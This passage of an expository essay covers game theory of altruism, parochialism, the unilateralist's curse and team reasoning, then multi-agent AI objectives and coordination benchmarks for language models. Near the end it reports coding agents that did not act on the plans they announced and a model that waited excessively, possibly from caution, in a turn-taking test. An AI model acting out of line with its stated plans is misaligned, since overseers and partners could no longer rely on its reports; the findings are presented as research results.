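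In the token game, a loyal player can't help the team without hurting the rivals, so spending the token doesn't prove hostility. Other experiments add a second fund that helps a player's own group without affecting the other group, and people usually prefer it. *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* (2015) cites a meta-analysis which found that wanting to help one's own group is a stronger motive than wanting to hurt the other. The paper also tested whether people became more hostile when they were mentally tired. *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, a comment on that experiment, points out that even the tired participants put more into the peaceful fund than the harmful one, so their attitude to the other group was less positive, but not negative.

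It is also hard to tell whether altruists are more biased than other people. *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* criticises earlier studies in which generous people gave more to their group's side of a contest. Generous people give more to any shared fund, so these contributions don't show that they like conflict. The experiment found no connection between a person's altruism and their hostility to outsiders.

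Two larger projects seem to contradict each other. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found that people favoured their own group in every country it covered, and that prosocial people discriminated more than selfish ones. But in four of the five studies by Böhm and colleagues, more altruistic people favoured their own group less. The difference probably comes from how they measured favouritism. A selfish person who has to pay for every gift gives nothing to anyone, and so looks impartial. Böhm and colleagues avoided this by having people divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with none for themselves. Altruists may therefore weigh outsiders more fairly than selfish people do, yet favour their own group more when they are giving away their own money.

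Böhm and colleagues had 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, play a game like the one with the tokens. Fans who were more altruistic spent more on hurting the other side, and so did fans who were more biased. But these attitudes, together with age and sex, explained only 12% of the variation in harmful spending. Among 425 supporters of the two main American parties, who also had the option of the peaceful fund, they explained 4%.

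Not everyone favours their own group either. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalysed data on 18,411 people in 42 societies and found that 48% cooperated most with people from their own country, 32% cooperated more with foreigners and strangers, and 20% treated them all the same.

### Donors who wait for each other

Loyalty affects charity too. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) describes a study in which people were willing to give about 30% more to flood victims from their own country than to victims from another. *Do Crises Increase Parochial Behavior?* (2026) compares British donations to local and non-local charities during the Covid pandemic. It concludes from the timing of the donations that people were responding to need or perceived need.

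Donors who care about exactly the same people can still fail to help them. Suppose two donors each have $1 that they could give to a shelter, and each values the good that either gift would do at 0.6. Giving costs a donor 1 and brings them only 0.6, so neither gives. Yet each gift would be worth 1.2 to the two donors together, and if both gave, each would come out 0.2 ahead. Suppose also that $1 is worth 3 to the shelter's residents, and that the donors value each gift at 0.6 because they give the residents' welfare a weight of 1/5. Then every gift that isn't made lowers total welfare by 2, because the residents lose 3 and the donor keeps 1.

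Economists describe the shelter's work as a public good for its donors, because everyone who cares about the residents benefits from it, whether or not they paid. More donors make the problem worse, since with ten of them a $1 gift would be worth 6 to the group and still nobody would give it. Two donors could solve this with a matching pledge. If each promises to give as much as the other, a donor's $1 brings the shelter $2, which that donor values at 1.2.

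The same reasoning predicts that donors will cut back when someone else gives, which economists call crowding out. Suppose each of the two donors has plenty of money and values a dollar given to the shelter at $1.50 until the shelter has $100, and at $0.60 after that. In equilibrium, they give $100 together. If a stranger gives $40, they give $60 together. If the government instead taxes each of them $20 and gives the money to the shelter, each can give $20 less, and the shelter still gets $100.

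Any split of the $100 is an equilibrium, so the donors' contributions may not add up to $100. The shelter gets nothing if each donor expects the other to pay, and $200 if neither expects it. Jim and Della had a similar problem with their presents, but here each donor would prefer the other to pay.

Crowding out is complete only if donors care about nothing but how much the shelter gets. Someone who also values their own part in helping will cut back less. The men in Raihani and Smith's marathon study usually gave more after a large donation, but rivalry or imitation could have hidden any crowding out.

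### When one optimist is enough

Full altruists would fund the shelter, because they would count the whole benefit. But even full altruists can disagree about the facts, and sometimes one of them can decide the outcome for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, so the information gets out anyway.

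Suppose five people could each publish, and publishing would do harm. Each judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the harmful act happens 41% of the time. In general, if each of N people makes this mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With twenty people, the chance is 88%, even if nobody is biased or selfish. If publishing took any effort, selfish people would do better here because they wouldn't publish.

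Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value. The reverse problem arises when everyone has to agree. If a good project needs all five people and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the UN Security Council may be of this kind, although national interests explain others.

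"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describes three ways to follow this principle. The obvious one is to share what they know before deciding, but this may be slow, may not end the disagreement, and isn't possible if the information itself is dangerous.

People who can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse in their own reasoning. Your decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else would have published. Suppose publishing is equally likely to do good or harm, and each of the five people judges correctly 90% of the time. If you are in favour and the other four are against, the odds are 729 to 1 that you are wrong. But if everyone held back for this reason, you would learn nothing from the others' silence, so you should trust your own judgement and publish.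 The best rule all five can follow without talking is for anyone in favour to publish about half the time. In Bostrom and colleagues' own model, people can tell strong evidence from weak, so they can require stronger evidence before publishing instead of choosing at random. Each person should be more cautious when more people could act.

People can also defer to the group in how they act while keeping their own opinions. They might obey an existing law, hold a vote, or let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the tallest person, who is easy to identify. In 1974, a group of American biologists agreed to stop their research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

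The next table compares these rules for the five people, assuming they are as likely to misjudge a good act as a harmful one.

| Rule | A harmful act happens | A good act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Anyone may act, but those in favour do so half the time | 23% | 5% |
| One chosen person decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

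Voting does best by far, but only because the five make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty report, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, whatever rule they use.

Deference can also block good acts. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could be real even if it has done good by offsetting too much deference.

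Some of these examples don't fit the model. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good, while many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. Slaveholders who opposed Tubman weren't making an honest mistake about the welfare of everyone involved, so there was no reason to give them a vote. The objection is stronger when a fair vote is impossible. In that case, by the figures in the table, letting anyone act is better than letting one person decide if good acts are more than about three times as common as equally harmful ones.

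### Agreeing on the facts but not on what is fair

More evidence can settle a disagreement about whether an act will do harm, but it may not help people who agree about the consequences and disagree about what is fair. Suppose two trustees of a charity have to divide $90,000 between a village of 1,000 people and a village of 2,000. One thinks the villages should get equal amounts, $45,000 each. The other thinks each person should count equally, so the small village should get $30,000 and the large one $60,000. Neither has a personal stake. Two full altruists who agreed on the facts wouldn't have this argument, because they would both choose the split that did the most good in total.

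The trustees submit their plans separately, and if the plans differ, the grant lapses. Suppose each trustee values their own plan at 1, the other's plan at some lower number, and a lapsed grant at 0. This game has the same structure as the doorway game, but the trustees differ over principles rather than places in the queue. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they fail more often the more strongly they feel about fairness.

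| Value of the other's plan | Chance that each insists on their own plan | Chance that the grant lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 83% |

A trustee who thinks an unfair division is worse than none will never give way, so two such trustees who disagree about what is fair are certain to lose the grant. Trustees who cared about neither fairness nor the villages could sign the first plan proposed.

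Talking helps if either trustee is willing to give way, but it favours the more stubborn one. A trustee who can't bear to see the villages get nothing will accept the other's plan. Two selfish people could settle by having one pay the other, but a trustee acting on principle may see the payment as a bribe.

They could split the difference, which would give the small village $37,500 and the large one $52,500, or toss a coin between the two plans. If each values the other's plan at 0.5, the toss is worth 0.75 to each, compared with 0.33 if they choose separately at random. But they first have to agree that the method is fair. The trustee who wants each person to count equally could object that a coin toss gives the claims of 1,000 people the same chance as those of 2,000.

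## Ways of choosing that avoid these failures

More concern for the two villages wouldn't help the trustees agree on a plan. Even when people agree about what would be best, concern doesn't necessarily help them switch to it if they are all doing something else.

Suppose twelve colleagues each use one of two messaging apps. Anyone on the good app gets 3 for each other colleague on it, and anyone on the bad app gets 2 for each other colleague on that one. Each gets 33 if everyone uses the good app and 22 if everyone uses the bad one. Alger and Weibull, who analyse games like this, describe the two choices as norms.

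If everyone is on the bad app, a person who switches alone loses 22, and the other eleven lose 2 each, which is another 22. The switcher's utility therefore falls by 22 + 22a, where a is the altruism weight. Altruism strengthens the case for staying, and no weight is high enough to remove the bad norm. Altruists, like selfish people, will switch only if they expect more than 40% of their colleagues to be on the good app, so altruism doesn't make people more willing to risk switching either.

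### Acting as if others would do the same

Moralists can escape the bad norm. A person's degree of morality, m, runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for a full moralist. When moralists consider an option, they imagine that each other person copies them with probability m and otherwise acts as they already expected. If everyone else is on the bad app, staying is worth 2 per colleague and switching is worth 3m per colleague. A moralist therefore switches if m is above 2/3, however large the group is. If m is above 2/3 for everyone, the good norm is the only equilibrium.

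Moralists also avoid the trap in the exam game. Studying is worth 2 to them whether or not the friend copies, and not studying is worth at most 0, so they study. In the altruist's dilemma, they refuse to help because mutual help would leave them worse off than mutual refusal.

The weakness of this approach is that the others may not switch too. If one colleague has a degree of morality above 2/3 and the other eleven are selfish, the moralist switches alone and gets nothing, and the group's total falls from 264 to 220. A lone altruist would have stayed on the bad app, leaving the total at 264. Alger and Weibull's condition implies that this problem arises in this game only in groups of at least four. In a group of three, each selfish person would get 3 by joining the moralist and 2 by staying with the other selfish person, so both would switch.

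Several moralists can get others to switch by switching first. The next table shows a group in which everyone starts on the bad app and switches when enough others have.

| Degree of morality | Number of people | Others who must switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 5 |

The two most moral people switch, and the rest follow in order until all twelve are on the good app, even though seven are selfish. If everyone had the average degree of morality instead, about 0.24, nobody would go first. Alger and Weibull likewise find that a varied population can move all the way to the good norm where a more uniform one gets stuck. But if the person whose degree of morality is 0.6 were selfish, only two people would switch, and the total would fall to 186.

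One objection is that choosing an app doesn't make anyone else choose it. Istrate (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)*, cites Jon Elster's criticism that this kind of reasoning rests on magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason like this, so it is worth knowing what happens when they do. That is a good reason to study moralists, but it doesn't make their reasoning good advice for someone whose colleagues are selfish.

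### Asking what we should do

A selfish person and an altruist both ask "What should I do?", and in the app game the answer depends on what they expect everyone else to do. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning, in which people ask "What should *we* do?" instead. A team reasoner works out which combination of choices would be best for the group, then does their part.

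Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set it out as an argument from four premises:

- I am a member of this group.
- Every member thinks of the group as a single agent.
- Every member wants the group to do as well as possible.
- One plan is better for the group than any other.

The conclusion is that I should do my part in that plan. In the basic version, the last three premises have to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. If they are common knowledge among the twelve colleagues, each of them switches to the good app. The conclusion doesn't depend on the others doing their part, so nobody waits for anybody else.

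Changing what people want doesn't have the same effect as team reasoning. In Gold and Sugden's example, a prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0, two team reasoners would cooperate, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even for full altruists.

Researchers disagree about whether team reasoning is different from having unusual preferences. Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, accepts that a suitable change in payoffs can reproduce its predictions, but points out that this is true of any theory that predicts what players will choose. In the app game, a private bonus of more than 22 for using the good app would make everyone switch. But it wouldn't explain why people who simply want the group to do well would choose that app, which is what the move from "I" to "we" is meant to explain.

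Gold and Sugden report that when people play a two-person version of the app game with neutral labels, the overwhelming majority choose the better option. In anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas for money, 40 to 50% of players typically cooperate. Team reasoning could explain both results, but attraction to high payoffs could also explain the first, and altruism could explain the second. The players in these experiments also have no history with each other, whereas the twelve colleagues have plenty of evidence that everyone uses the bad app.

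Bacharach allowed for doubt about who else is team reasoning. Take just two colleagues, and suppose each has a probability w of thinking as a team and otherwise stays on the bad app. If team reasoners switch, each person gets an average of

3w² + 2(1 − w)²

because they get nothing when only one of them switches. This is better than the 2 they would get by staying only if w is above 4/5. So a team reasoner who knows this probability may sensibly stay with the bad norm.

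In Sugden's version, people do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others see themselves as members of the group and accept the same reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, but only once enough have done so. In a dilemma where even a lone cooperator raises the total, Bacharach's team reasoner would cooperate with someone who is sure to defect, but Sugden's would not.

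Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that it can be rational to choose the outcome that is best for everyone if a player identifies with the group. The choice depends on which group that is. In the contest between two teams with tokens, a player who asks "What should my team do?" will conclude that the team should fight. The players keep their tokens only if they identify with all six players rather than just their own team.

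### Working with whoever is willing

Team reasoning is simplest when everybody takes part. Regan proposes a theory called co-operative utilitarianism for situations where some people won't. It has five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort to bring about the best consequences.
2. Work out who else is willing and able to do the same.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond.
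4. Find the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others will do.
5. Do your part in that plan.

Suppose some of the twelve colleagues are co-operators and the others will never leave the bad app. The total falls from 264 to 228 if nine people switch but rises to 274 if ten do, so the co-operators should switch only if there are at least ten of them. But if the others are selfish and can change apps later, five co-operators are enough, because everyone else will then want to follow.

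A lone co-operator among people who won't switch stays on the bad app, and so avoids the harm that a lone moralist does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, says that various rule-based theories fail when only one person follows them. Regan wants a theory to be "adaptable", meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, achieve the best results they can as a group given what everyone else does. Act-utilitarianism isn't adaptable, because Whiff and Poof can both satisfy it without pushing their buttons.

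The second step is the hard part. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate but each thinks the other isn't, both may leave their buttons alone and get 6 instead of 10. The definition of a co-operator also seems circular, because it includes correctly identifying the other co-operators. Regan constructs a procedure that avoids the circle and takes each person a finite number of steps. This shows that the theory is logically possible, but not that twelve colleagues could easily apply it. Regan says the book is mainly concerned with theory, not practice.

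An agreement would help them recognise each other. But Regan points out that people often keep an agreement only because they expect others to, so they still need some of the same confidence in each other.

Hayward also argues that utilitarians can do better by thinking of their options collectively, and rejects the reply that this is only a rule of thumb for finding the right acts under act-utilitarianism. The app game supports Hayward on this point, because act-utilitarianism implies that people on the bad app should stay there.

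### The best that others can do for you

In a Berge equilibrium, the other players give each player the highest payoff they can, given that player's own choice. Mutual help in the altruist's dilemma is an example.

*Mutual support in games* shows that mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Whether Row cooperates or defects, Column can do most for Row by cooperating, so mutual defection doesn't qualify. Mutual cooperation is also the only Berge equilibrium in chicken and in some versions of the stag hunt.

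The app game, however, has two Berge equilibria, the good norm and the bad one. If I am on the bad app, the best thing my colleagues can do for me is to be on it too. The same thing happens in the exam game, where a student who isn't studying does best if the friend isn't studying either. In two-person games, the Berge equilibria are exactly the equilibria of players who each count only the other's payoff, so we should expect such players to have the same failures.

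Some games have no Berge equilibrium unless players randomise. *Mutual support in games* gives an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which two housemates each paint their own bedroom white or yellow. One wants the rooms to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever colours they choose, one of them would be happier if the other had chosen differently.

Even when there is only one Berge equilibrium, a player who does their part in it can't be sure of benefiting. For example, someone who cooperates with a defector gives support without receiving any. So a player also needs to expect the others to be equally supportive.

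### When two plans are equally good

Now suppose both apps are worth 3 per colleague. The fourth premise of team reasoning is then false, because no plan is better than all the others, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do. Regan's co-operators can also find two best plans at step four, and they still need a way to pick the same one.

Moralists have the same problem. An established convention would settle the choice for most people, but a full moralist (m = 1) considers only what would happen if everyone made the same choice, so they have no reason to prefer the app that all their colleagues already use.

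Istrate calculates how much people can lose this way if they choose as if everyone will copy them. The "price of miscoordination" is what each player would get if they all followed the same best plan, divided by what each gets if they choose among the best plans at random. The odds used for the random choice are those that make this ratio as large as possible.

Suppose two colleagues each choose the first app with probability p. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p = 1/2. At that value, they match half the time and get 1.5 each on average, whereas always matching would give them 3 each. The ratio between these payoffs is 2, the highest possible for two players and two plans. If a mismatch were worth 1 to each of them instead of nothing, they would average 2, and the ratio would be 1.5.

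With n players and r equally good plans, the price can be as high as r^(n − 1). If twelve people choose between two plans and get nothing unless all twelve match, the price is 2,048. In the app game, where each matching pair counts separately, it is still only 2. Istrate's proof also assumes that everyone chooses with the same odds. If one of two colleagues always picks the first app and the other always picks the second, they never match and get nothing.

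Istrate's remedy has players share a random result. Two colleagues could each toss a coin and tell each other how it landed, then use the first app if the coins match and the second if they don't. This needs no outside signal, but they have to agree beforehand on which result stands for which app.

The same method can give people different roles. In a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people can each enter for a prize, and someone wins only if nobody else enters. If they act separately and all enter with the same probability, the best choice is 1/20, and someone wins 38% of the time. Suppose instead that each person is assigned a different number from 0 to 19 and announces a random number in that range. They add up the announced numbers and divide by 20, and only the person whose assigned number equals the remainder enters. Someone then wins every time, and everybody has an equal chance.

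### Four Golden Rules

People who have all learned the Golden Rule might seem to have a shared way of choosing already. But Bergstrom distinguishes four versions of it, each of which has a person maximise something different:

- **Love your neighbour as yourself:** the sum of both payoffs. Someone who follows this is a full altruist.
- **Do to others as you would have them do to you:** the neighbour's payoff alone.
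- **Don't do to others what you wouldn't want done to you:** your own payoff, as long as you don't harm your neighbour.
- **Act as you would want everyone to act:** your own payoff if your neighbour did the same. Someone who follows this is a full moralist.

The table shows what two people do if both follow the same rule. The first row applies Bergstrom's definitions to two colleagues choosing between apps worth 3 and 2. The dilemmas use numbers that fit Bergstrom's two cases.

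| Game | Love your neighbour | Do to others | Don't do to others | Act as everyone should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good app or bad app | Both on either app | Both on either app | Both on either app | Both on the good app |
| Giving an $80 scotch worth $60 to the recipient | Neither gives | Both give | Neither gives | Neither gives |
| Coin toss for $100 and $20 | Winner gives $40 | Both give everything | Neither gives | Winner gives $40 |
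| Dilemma with T = 10, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 | One cooperates | Both cooperate | Depends on what counts as harm | Both cooperate |
| Dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 6, S = 0 | Both cooperate or both defect | Both cooperate | Depends on what counts as harm | Both cooperate |

None of the rules is best in every row. In the first dilemma, the highest total is 10, when one person cooperates and the other defects. People who love their neighbours can reach it if they agree on who cooperates, and they average 8.5 even in the equilibrium where they choose at random. People who act as they would want everyone to act both cooperate, for a total of 8. In the second dilemma, acting as you would want everyone to act guarantees a total of 16, while people who love their neighbours may get stuck at 12.

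Two people who say they follow the Golden Rule may also have different versions in mind. If one friend does to others as she would have them do to her, and the other loves his neighbour as himself, she buys him the scotch and he buys her nothing. She is $80 worse off, and he gets scotch worth $60 to him.

Bergstrom says that moralists rarely distinguish between these rules. One reason may be that loving your neighbour often leads to the same behaviour as acting the way everyone should, when people can adjust what they do by small amounts. In a public goods game that Alger and Weibull analyse, each player's payoff is the square root of the total contribution minus the square of their own. Two selfish people contribute about 0.31 each, while two full altruists or two full moralists contribute 0.5 each. If two altruists start at 0.31, either can raise their combined payoff by giving a little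 more, and they can continue until each gives 0.5. Colleagues on the bad app can't improve their situation gradually like this, because their combined payoff falls as soon as one of them leaves.

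## Choosing objectives for AI agents that interact

The designer of an AI agent can choose how much weight it gives to other agents' payoffs, whereas people can't easily change how much they care about each other. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shift towards actions that earn more. Designers usually make such an agent prosocial by adding a share of the other agents' rewards to its own.

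### What sharing rewards does

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write an agent's reward as

own reward + λ × average of the other agents' rewards

Because λ applies to an average, it differs from the altruism weight a. In a group of eleven, an agent with λ = 1 counts each of the ten others at a = 1/10. The agents become full altruists only when λ is 10, and each agent's reward is then the group's total. If λ is −1 for every agent, the rewards always add up to zero and the agents are pure rivals.

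Full sharing removes every conflict of interest, but it doesn't settle which joint plan to follow. There may be several equally good plans, or the agents may be stuck in a bad one, as Whiff and Poof are when neither pushes. Even when agents share enough, by Apt and Schäfer's measure, to make the best outcome an equilibrium, learning agents may not reach it.

### Learning to hunt together

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt. Hunting together gave each agent a payoff of 2, foraging gave 1 whatever the other agent did, and the payoff for hunting alone varied. If the payoff for hunting alone is −4, a selfish agent does better by hunting only when the probability that its partner hunts is above 5/6. For a full altruist, the threshold is 5/12.

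When one agent forages, its partner learns to expect this and forages too, so selfish pairs often settle on foraging, the worse equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that increasing the weight either agent puts on the other's payoff widens the range of starting expectations from which both learn to hunt. In their two-player experiments, making one agent fully altruistic worked almost as well as making both altruistic. A developer who controls only one agent can therefore increase that agent's own payoff by making it less selfish.

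One altruist has less influence in larger groups. When five agents were connected in a star, an altruist at the centre made a good outcome much more likely, but when every agent played with every other, one altruist made little difference. In a minimum-effort game, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in games that aren't stag hunts. They add that including other agents' rewards in an agent's own can make its reward noisier and so slow learning.

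In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) left agents selfish but let them give each other part of their reward. In a one-shot game, an agent always does better by keeping its reward, so gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibria. But agents give gifts early in training, before they learn this. The gifts make hunting less risky, and more pairs learn to hunt together. The gifts stop by the end of training.

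### Who cleans the river

Cleanup is a standard test in which agents earn a reward for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and agents can't pick apples while they are cleaning.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained two agents on a version in which cleaning failed half the time. Their objective combined a fairness term with altruism based on social value orientation, psychologists' term for how someone weighs their own outcomes against other people's. The table compares this objective with three simpler ones. An equality of 0 means one agent got all the reward.

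| Objective | Total reward per step | Equality (0 to 1) | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward, less a penalty for inequality | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

Sharing rewards equally raised the total by half, but one agent did all the cleaning while the other got nearly all the apples. The shared reward is the same whoever picks an apple, so it doesn't discourage this split. Equal sharing was also inefficient, since the combined objective produced far more apples for about the same amount of cleaning. In further tests, more altruism led to more cleaning, and a stronger fairness term spread the work and the apples more evenly. When the agents gave almost no weight to their own reward, both the work and the apples were divided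 much less equally. Wei and colleagues also note that their agents tended not to punish free riders, as Bernheim and Stark would have expected of altruists.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* reports a similar experiment from 2026 with seven agents. When every agent's reward was the group's total, the group picked about 40 apples per episode. Only two agents learned to pick apples, and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality), was near 0.8. When the agents instead used a fairness objective, the sum of the logarithms of their rewards, the group picked about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

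The agents that shared the total reward failed at their own objective, which was to pick as many apples as possible. They don't seem to have found a good plan. An agent that shares six others' rewards gets most of its reward whatever it does, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped. A better learning algorithm might narrow the gap, and the researchers suggest trying newer ones. Even with the fairness objective, full sharing did worse than partial sharing. The best altruism weight was 0.7 with one learning algorithm and 0.5 with another, whose results were unstable.

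A fairness objective can also make it harder to leave a bad equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 1, ordinary altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium once the weight on the other agent's payoff reaches 0.29, and mutual defection stops being one above 0.5. If the agents use the logarithms of payoffs instead, mutual cooperation needs a weight of only 0.11, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at a weight of 1. At that weight, maximizing the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the payoffs, which is 16 when both agents defect and 10 when only one does.

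An agent's objective could also include guilt. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026), two agents took turns choosing either a safe payoff or a gamble for both of them. An agent that gambled was penalized if its partner got less than the gamble's average payoff. The size of the penalty came from data on how 40 people felt after making such choices.

| Guilt weight | How often agents chose the safe payoff |
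|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 (fitted to people) | 46% |
| People in the original experiment | 48% |

The close match is weak evidence for the fitted weight, because the estimate wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44) and each version had only one training run. Matching people is also a different aim from raising total welfare. Only one agent decides in each round, so the game can't show whether guilt creates coordination problems.

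### Partners that have never met

Agents that train together can settle on a convention that works only between them. Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they choose the same lever out of five, where four levers give a reward of 10 each and the fifth gives 8. Agents that train together may learn to use the second lever every time, but an agent from another team may have learned a different one. If two agents from different teams each chose at random among the best four, they would average only 2.5 each. They would do better to choose the fifth, the only lever that stands out. Other-Play, a training method from 2020, prevents agents from relying on differences that are only labels, such as "second" and "third".

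In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In one of their games, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 together, and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can let Bob see the animal, which takes 5 from their total and so guarantees them 5. She can instead signal by leaving a light on or off, which takes nothing from their total, but they have never agreed what the light means. If Bob guesses, the light is better on average only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read it correctly.

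The two players share one reward, so they have no conflict of interest, yet most models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat. In one game GPT-5.2 took Gemini's signal to mean a dog, and each model's written reasoning treated its own reading as the usual one. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from showing Bob the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and the copies still didn't agree on a signal.

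Giving the models a short written rule to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one helped. With this rule, they consistently showed the animal. Across nine games, the rule reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

Newer models aren't reliably better at this. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

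### Five philosophers and five forks

Dijkstra's work on computers that share a resource led to a well-known puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to language models. At each step, a model could pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. A game counted as a deadlock if at any point every fork was taken and nobody had two, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. When all five philosophers acted at once, the rates were:

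| Player | Games with a deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 |

Random players deadlocked least often, but three of the models served more meals than they did. A deadlock was sometimes temporary, because a philosopher could still put down a fork. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, so small differences between models mean little.

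Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change | Games with a deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of talk before each step | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of talk | 0% | 0.56 |
| An instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| An instruction to delay at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| A fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |

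Under the fixed order, philosophers with even numbers started with the right fork and those with odd numbers started with the left. Two pairs of neighbours therefore each reached for a shared fork, which left two forks free, so somebody could pick up a second. The philosophers ate the most meals under this order, and it needed no extra messages, while three rounds of talk required running the model four to five times as often. One round of talk was probably too short for five agents to settle on different roles.

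DPBench tests what happens when identical agents face the same choice. Nobody gave these agents altruistic goals, but altruism wouldn't have solved the problem, for the same reason it doesn't solve the doorway game. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure among agents that did share a goal. Groups of ten had to guess numbers that added up to a secret total, and learned only whether their sum was too high or too low. If the total is 85 and everyone guesses 8, the sum is too low, but if everyone then moves to 9, it is too high. Five agents need to move to 9 while the other five stay at 8, but most groups kept swinging between too high and too low.

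Talking also doesn't help agents coordinate if they don't do what they say. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents that told each other their plans often didn't keep to them, and that communication alone didn't improve coordination. In DPBench, Gemini acted on 76% of the intentions it announced during three rounds of talk.

One DPBench result resembles excessive courtesy. When the philosophers took turns to act, which should make the problem easy, four of the six kinds of player never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of games. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions in those games, compared with 11% for Gemini, and the philosophers held on to single forks until time ran out. This could be deference, caution or poor planning. A direct test would be to tell the agents to consider each other's meals and check whether they wait longer.

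### Models that withhold free help

Some language models help each other too little even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks for 20 rounds and told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. Each task needed four pieces of information, which other copies usually held. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender kept it too.

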